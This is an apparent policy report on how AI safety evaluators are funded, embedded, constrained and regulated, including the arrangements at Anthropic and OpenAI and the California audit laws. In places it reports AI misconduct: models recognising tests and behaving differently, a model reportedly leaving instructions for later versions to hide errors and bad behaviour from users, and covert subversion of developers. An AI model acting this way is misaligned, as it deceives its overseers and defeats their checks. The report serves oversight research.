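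| Back-check particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of that difference, and limiting the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was not significant.

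The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Honest audits reduced pollution mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had serious penalties to fear. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of the regulator's actions against plants polluting at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of those against plants at under 1.5 times the limit.

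Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the experiment can isolate the effect of the whole package. Every plant in the new system received random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The sample was too small to test each one on its own.

The evidence on accuracy pay, which began a year later, is weaker. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system relative to the old one, after allowing for earlier trends. The bonus is a likely cause, but anything else that changed that year only for those auditors could also explain the rise. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants in the old system after a recent back-check, which tentatively suggests that back-checks mattered.

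Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the results can't be due only to better auditors joining it. If higher pay had worked simply by giving auditors more money to do good work, their reports should have improved under both systems.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still make up readings. If auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the improvement might fade if the auditors and the people checking them eventually colluded.

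### Paying AI assessors from a pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar change for AI. Leading developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, for example 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

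Raji and colleagues earlier recommended that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, whose standards are still at an early stage.

The Gujarat experiment supports taking the selection and payment of auditors away from the audited company, but only in combination with back-checks (repeat tests) and, in the second year, pay for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie's plan includes approved methods and rules for the profession, but not back-checks or pay for accuracy. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit on auditors too, so rotation alone won't make up for their absence.

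Repeat tests are harder in AI than in pollution monitoring, where two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar results. Two teams testing the same AI model may disagree in good faith because one wrote better instructions or allowed more attempts. Paying assessors for agreement could also encourage them to copy each other's methods and miss the same dangers.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person paying secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. An AI fund could give assessors some models with a known dangerous ability and see who fails to report it. It could also repeat every important assessment rather than rely on random checks alone. If the fund randomly checks 20% of reports, an assessor who slants five reports has a 33% chance of avoiding every check, but one who slants a single report has an 80% chance.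 In AI, one report on a major model might be the only one that matters.

A fund also needs the power to make companies cooperate. Plants in Gujarat risked losing water and electricity if they refused an audit, yet only about 70% submitted one each year. An AI developer could leave a voluntary fund after a critical report or refuse to give assessors enough access. If four developers each supplied a quarter of the money, the fund's managers might soften their demands to keep a developer from leaving.

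Accounting has a compulsory levy, but it funds the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, rather than the auditors themselves. Public companies and brokers will pay the PCAOB $306 million in 2026. No single company can threaten to withhold its share, though the SEC's cut to the PCAOB's budget shows that a levy doesn't free an inspector from political pressure.

The laboratory experiments suggest that assessors should answer to the fund as their client, as well as be paid by it. This could be difficult for embedded evaluators, who work alongside the developer's staff. Frequent rotation would help them stay independent of the developer, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to understand the client.

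Pooled payment does not remove conflicts of interest created by what an assessor sells to others. If a fund paid Apollo Research to test a developer's monitoring system, Apollo would no longer need to please that developer, but it would still sell Watcher to customers who might want an alternative to that system. The fund could exclude assessors that sell defences, much as Sarbanes-Oxley limits what auditors may sell to their clients, but this would leave fewer qualified assessors to choose from.

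## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies still choose their own assessors, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let some assessors work inside the company. These embedded evaluators remain employees of outside organisations and can see some or most of what the company's staff can see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

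Outside testers had mostly worked with the models themselves. Since GPT-4, for example, OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release. Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. He told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results from such tests are hard to apply outside the test setting. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a deceptive model could behave well during evaluation and differently once customers use it.

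An evaluator inside the company can examine evidence that is unavailable to someone who can only send questions to a finished model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a proposal by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) for investigating incidents. Investigators would read transcripts of what the model did, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

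### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can redact only narrowly defined information from METR's reports, and METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

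Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking a large say over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

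News reports differ on the restrictions on customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's technical design). Reuters described all three as off limits to METR. An earlier version of its story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, listed them as grounds for redaction and included only "certain" architecture details. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, also treats them as grounds for redaction. If METR can read a document and only has to leave it out of the report, it can still tell readers whether the omission matters, which it can't do for a document it never sees.

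A model's architecture can affect its safety. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. This would make the model harder to monitor, but the company would consider the design a valuable secret.

Legal privilege could become a larger gap if companies have their lawyers commission incident reviews. PwC Australia used privilege to withhold many documents from the tax office. AI companies now have more reason to involve lawyers early, since California sued OpenAI in November over what it called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

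Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Caution is reasonable because details of such weapons could help an attacker. But a right of approval covers the whole review, including criticism that contains no dangerous details.

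Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator before its agreement with METR, but in October it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has a defined task, which determines the access OpenAI grants it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

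Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which OpenAI calls subversion. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

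In the first stage, Apollo will see selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, monitoring systems and behaviour those systems have flagged. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI may restrict access for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property. The Geek also gives a reason to take the claims seriously, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions during its training for later versions to hide errors and bad behaviour from users.

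METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

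Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the published terms fall short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked credible partners and plausibly met its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, but had not kept Altman's promise.

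One advantage of a narrow task is that readers can tell whether the evaluator finished it. Apollo has to reach a conclusion on each of four written claims or explain why it couldn't. An evaluator with general access could spend months inside a company and publish only what happened to catch its attention. The weakness is that the company chooses the task. OpenAI's four claims, for example, concern the behaviour of models, not whether managers acted on warnings from their own staff.

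### Redaction and publication

OpenAI had already tried a stricter arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test part of its internal systems. Reuters reported that both researchers had escorts on site and used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers of the summary couldn't tell how much, if anything, had been removed.

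| | Pilot at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two, for three weeks | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | What OpenAI provides for testing four claims |
| What the company may redact | Sensitive information | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence |
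| What evaluators may say about redactions | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement | That they disagree, and why | How the redactions affect their conclusions |
| What the public gets | A broad summary | METR's own assessments | Two reports |

Apollo's terms are better than the pilot's, but OpenAI's redaction right is still broad because "confidential" could describe almost anything inside a company. Apollo might have to publish a conclusion without the evidence for it, and readers would then have to trust Apollo much as they previously had to trust OpenAI. Anthropic's categories are defined by subject, so an outsider can at least ask whether a removed passage was about customers.

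Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive. If a training record is both confidential and embarrassing, OpenAI can cite confidentiality, and Apollo can't prove that embarrassment was the deciding reason. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affected its conclusions is therefore the more useful safeguard.

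In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria in its published review. For its May report on several developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR accepted a weaker position and could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

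### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests, but he still preferred the arrangement to nothing. John Strand, who owns another security company, called it the best news he had seen all week.

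Six evaluators can rule out a common problem in the records they can reach, but they are likely to miss a rare one. Suppose they read 500 randomly chosen records of a model's work. If the model misbehaves in a share p of all records, the chance that they see at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That is over 99% if the model misbehaves once in 100 records, but only about 5% if it does so once in 10,000. In a system that does millions of tasks, a problem that rare could still occur hundreds of times.

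The evaluators could have an AI model read more of the records, but they would depend on the model's judgement of what counts as misbehaviour. They could also narrow the question, as Apollo has done at OpenAI. Krell's objection applies most strongly to METR, whose assessments may cover any of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. He wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

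METR also has less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. A bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't replace or dismiss the examiner. METR is at Anthropic by agreement. If it found something alarming, it could publish its findings, but it could not order Anthropic to change anything.

METR is freer to publish its findings than a bank examiner, who normally has to keep them confidential. But a bank regulator can use its legal powers to act on a secret report, while METR can only publicise what it finds. A redaction that would make little difference to the regulator could therefore make METR's work largely ineffective.

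### What employees can tell an evaluator

Company employees can make up for some of the shortage of evaluators, because an engineer who knows about the one bad record in 10,000 can point them to it. Von Arx said that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. OpenAI has stricter rules for Apollo, whose team may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

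Apollo also cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor flagged a model's behaviour and a manager switched off the alert. If OpenAI confirms this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it but Apollo finds the alert in the logs, Apollo can still publish, subject to redaction. If Apollo can't access the logs, readers may learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what it was. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, since an employee can be mistaken or bear a grudge, but it works worst for claims that only an insider could know about.

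Staff had reason to be careful before these terms existed. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

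OpenAI disputed their account, saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. When OpenAI announced those contracts in November, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

Both accounts of the dismissals could be true. If an employee sent an evaluator a document that company policy forbade him to share, he could honestly say he lost his job for talking to an evaluator, even if OpenAI was also correct to call it a breach. To judge whether the punishment was fair, an outsider would need to know what the men shared, whether their jobs allowed it, and how OpenAI treats similar breaches that don't involve evaluators.

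Employees' fear of retaliation can damage an audit even if the fear is unfounded. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company. But an employee who believes that talking to an evaluator could get her fired will probably not do it, and the evaluator won't learn what she would have said.

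Chaperones at banks and rating agencies also supervise conversations, but they do so to protect the analyst. When OpenAI has to know about a conversation before it becomes substantive, the company being examined sees who talks to its examiner. An employee who wanted to report her manager would have to let OpenAI know that she had approached Apollo.

Protected contact would let any employee speak privately to an evaluator and bar the company from retaliating, much as FINRA bars banks from punishing analysts for unfavourable research. METR's proposal for private staff interviews covers part of this. The company could still prohibit employees from sharing customer data or other secrets, as long as it specified the limits in writing beforehand. Employees could then know whether they were breaking a rule, and the company could more easily defend dismissing someone for a real breach.

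### Evaluators' commercial ties

Even evaluators with full access may have reasons to soften their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, the same kind of arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced with random assignment. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Tom's Guide cited the letter in connection with Accenture.

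Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but this planned spending doesn't show how much either earns from the other.

The joint business is the more serious tie. As with Arthur Andersen and Enron, Accenture's fee for evaluating Anthropic should be compared with its earnings from selling services based on Claude. If those earnings are much larger than the fee, a critical report could put more than the evaluation contract at risk. Even if Anthropic did not retaliate, the report could hurt Accenture by making Claude harder to sell. By the standard of the open letter, Accenture should not be an embedded evaluator at Anthropic unless the joint business is insignificant.

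Goodfire will use its own commercial platform at OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. Such work can be just as useful, but helping to debug a training run is a different job from telling the public whether the run was safe. An engineer who has helped to fix a model is also poorly placed to judge the result.

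Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire may still hope for another offer, and its owners could lose far more by annoying a possible buyer than by losing a single contract. An auditor who hopes to work for a client one day faces a similar conflict. Goodfire could reduce the problem by promising not to sell to OpenAI for several years after the assessment.

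**Apollo Research** will now assess whether OpenAI could detect subversion, while still selling its own monitoring tool, Watcher. It also has reason to please OpenAI. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo has assessed OpenAI's models before, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

The open letter's rule would not cover the conflict over Watcher, because the rule concerns business with the company under assessment and Apollo can sell Watcher to anyone. The conflict is also larger than it was when Apollo attacked monitors from outside, because the six people it embeds will see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. OpenAI's redaction right covers what Apollo publishes, but stopping a returning evaluator from advising the Watcher team would require a barrier inside Apollo.

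**METR.** METR has the fewest commercial ties of these evaluators. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, for which two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days working at OpenAI. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It can afford this because it raises money elsewhere. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few evaluators could raise that much, so a ban on paid assessments would leave companies with few assessors to choose from.

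METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models and for the tokens to use them. A company that disliked a report could refuse to invite METR back, which would hurt METR because its work requires seeing unreleased models. The Hugging Face report shows how much influence a company can have without paying. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI set the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July. METR listed several matters outside its scope, including earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation.

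OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR (2026) made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Under FINRA's rules, a bank analyst may show a draft to the company it covers only to check the facts. A company that can comment on tone has more influence over a report than those rules allow, even if every change improves the report. METR did disclose the changes, and it stated in a summary reposted by Pacifici (2026) that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report.

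METR faces a different problem because it has staff at Anthropic while it assesses OpenAI's largest training run. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information. It does not sell defences, but it may need its own information barrier to keep what it learns at one developer from the staff it sends to the other.

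## Standards and laws for AI auditors

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under separately negotiated contracts, so readers must study the terms to know how much to trust a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a common scale for judging this, and a group of evaluators has written a shared standard of conduct. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

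### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At a higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor still assumes | Length and rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Now |
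| 2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, past incidents, records of decisions, and staff interviews | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | The inner workings of every model, and any process or relevant employee | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
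| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records down to the hardware, and surprise inspections | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are forecasts made in January 2026, and the last two depend on heavy early investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for every developer whose models are within a year of the best, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

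An auditor at Level 1 might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The model might still be able to do so with better instructions, or the company might have a more capable version that it didn't mention.

At Level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. This is the lowest level at which an auditor could expect to catch a company picking its most convenient results. A company that sells defences against its own models' abilities would therefore need at least a Level 2 audit to answer the suspicion that it overstates or understates those abilities.

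Level 3 lets the auditor examine anything and follow major decisions as they happen. At Level 4, which borrows from arms control, the auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

On this scale, METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to Level 2. METR's access is broad but not complete, and its team is small. Apollo Research has some Level 2 access at OpenAI, but only to test four claims.

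Brundage and colleagues also warn against treating one audited model as representative of the whole company. For example, an audit of OpenAI's ordinary model would reveal very little about what approved customers can do with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far fewer hacking requests.

### Shares, fees and jobs

Brundage and colleagues would forbid a lead auditor to own shares directly in the company under audit. A lead auditor with an indirect stake, for example through an index fund, would have to disclose it. Other team members could keep shares they own directly if they disclosed them, since the field is small, many of its experts hold shares in AI companies, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

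An audit firm should also avoid depending on any single client. Other professions often cap the fees from one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. A firm whose clients all pay the same would need at least 11 of them to stay below 10%, which would be difficult because so few companies build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, and note that income from other work could also help a firm meet it.

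That other work can create a new conflict of interest. As Apollo earns more from Watcher, for example, it depends less on any one developer's fees but gains more from findings that help to sell Watcher. A limit on dependence therefore also requires a rule on what the auditor may sell. Brundage and colleagues call for strict boundaries between audits and services such as consulting, but they don't list the services an auditor should give up. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act includes such a list for accountants.

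Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers, but do not say how long these should last. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The subcontractor might then do the real work while the lead auditor is in charge in name only. Brundage and colleagues accept that this could happen under any rule, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

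Level 1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods and several sources of revenue, and Level 3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. An auditor paid by the developer it audits therefore cannot go beyond Level 2, however much access it has.

Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers and regulators especially promising, but don't choose between the four options because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers lose money when an auditor understates a risk they cover. They have less reason to worry about harm above a policy's limit, which the worst AI accidents might exceed. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the insurance option. Others work for METR, Apollo and Transluce,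 which could gain work if audits became common.

The paper's clearest warning against letting companies check themselves comes from aviation. By the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% perceived undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Embedded evaluators are better placed because they keep an outside employer, although that employer still needs the AI company's permission to return.

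European product safety rules combine self-certification with outside checks. A manufacturer tests its product, declares that it meets the rules and accepts legal responsibility if it doesn't. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design and run tests. Retailers and insurers ask for documents from this process, so a manufacturer that skips it has trouble selling the product.

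### The evaluators' own standard

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires an evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Evaluators must also be free to choose their own methods and measures of success.

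SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard to its tests of whether models could help someone make biological weapons:

- **Access.** It asks for a version of the model without safety filters, to learn what the model could do if someone got around them. If its access was too limited for a sound judgement, its public report states this.
- **Independence.** It charges some companies for the cost of an assessment and accepts nothing from others, and it discloses which. No developer may control its research.
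- **Transparency.** It publishes its results along with the tests, tools and model versions it used, unless the details are dangerous or confidential.
- **Redaction.** Developers can point out confidential business information in a draft, but they can't remove unfavourable results. SecureBio tells readers whether a redaction affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also follows some practices of its own. It keeps a private set of test questions and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on the shared questions. A much better score on the shared questions would suggest that the model had seen them in training. Where it can safely publish, SecureBio issues its own report alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote it out of context.

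SecureBio's current work at Anthropic doesn't fit this last practice well, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This may not break SecureBio's principles, which cover assessments of models, because Anthropic asked it to review a chapter of a risk report. But embedded evaluators do a lot of this kind of review, and readers of those reviews need the same protection from selective publication.

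SecureBio's account of the conflict-of-interest rules covers funding, control and disclosure, but mentions no ban on selling other products to the company being assessed. The standard is also voluntary, so an evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation may find it hard to insist on terms that a competing evaluator is willing to drop.

### California's two laws

SB 813 lets a state body, the Government Operations Agency, designate expert AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, and the agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering.

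A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that only measures how well a model can hack would probably not have to register. The table compares the final texts, which appear in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who may pay | The assessed company, at "reasonable market rates" that don't depend on the result | The audited company, if the fee is reasonable |
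| What independence means | No operational or management dependence on the company, and freedom from its control over conclusions | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence or objectivity |
| Selling security products to the same company | No express ban, but the agency must consider how the auditor manages financial ties | No express ban, but auditors may not evaluate their own work |
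| Who receives what | The agency and the legislature get a yearly report on the auditor's methods and any changes in its funding | The audited company gets the audit report |
| Main penalty | Loss of the designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

Setting audit fees at the market rate is a weak safeguard. In Gujarat, that rate was well below the cost of a proper environmental audit. Requiring fees to at least cover the necessary work would address this problem more directly.

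AB 1405 prohibits auditors from evaluating a system that they designed, implemented or operated for the client, which makes it stricter about security products than the table might suggest. If Apollo installed Watcher at a developer, the law would probably bar Apollo from a covered audit of that developer's monitoring.

If the developer used no Apollo product, the answer would depend on whether Apollo's sales to other customers count as an interest that could impair its objectivity. The wording is broad enough to include those sales, unlike the rule in the evaluators' open letter. The agency may adopt further professional standards, so it could settle the question with an explicit rule.

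Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law is weaker, forbidding individual auditors to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. The law also bars an auditor from assigning to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

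Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. If an accountant breaks the law, the agency refers the case to the state's accountancy board. A licensed accountant and another auditor with the same commercial tie could therefore face different rules and investigators.

An audit report under AB 1405 must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is useful to the company's board, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The law protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct by the auditor. It doesn't protect the audited company's employees when they speak to the auditor, and that protection was the one that mattered in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

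### Compulsory audits and voluntary promises

Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. A legal requirement prevents developers from avoiding scrutiny by not hiring an auditor. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations often do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law.

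The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between the two approaches. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can more easily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must arrange independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, if they can find qualified assessors. Because so few assessors are available, a company could use this exception without having searched thoroughly. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

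The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but a signatory that broke its promise by never hiring an auditor would not be breaking the law.

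Stronger rules may follow. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers, and whether it should define an adequate audit. In Congress, the Frontier Act would add testing requirements to federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September.

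### The dispute over licensed verifiers

SB 813 began as a more ambitious plan. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, as the bill's source. Freedman argues that government should set outcome-based safety standards and license private verifiers to check whether developers meet them. Developers who voluntarily obtained certification would receive partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence.

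Freedman believes this would separate technical facts from political decisions about what to enforce. Verifiers would also compete to find better ways to measure safety, which a single government agency might be slow to do. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark made a similar proposal in 2023. Clark now leads the Anthropic Institute, so at least one supporter works for a company that such verifiers would examine.

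In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl replies that the verifiers would compete to please developers. He compares them with credit rating agencies, which also had government approval but lost business when they were strict. A developer would likewise choose the verifier that met the government's minimum most quickly and cheaply.

In many markets, customers would oppose lax standards. Someone who buys a building wants it to survive a fire, even if the builder would prefer a weaker fire code. Scholl doubts that AI customers would oppose them too, because neither they nor the developers bear all the harm from a disaster. Some customers might even see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer was focusing on useful features.

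The threat of losing a licence may also be too remote to change this. The rating agencies profited for years before their errors became obvious. Scholl adds that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000. Suppose leniency wins a verifier one extra $1 million audit a year, with a profit of $200,000. Even if the verifier were certain to be caught, a $745,000 fine would cost it less than four years of that profit.

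California's legislature removed some of what Scholl objects to. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case, so a lenient certificate is less useful to a developer.

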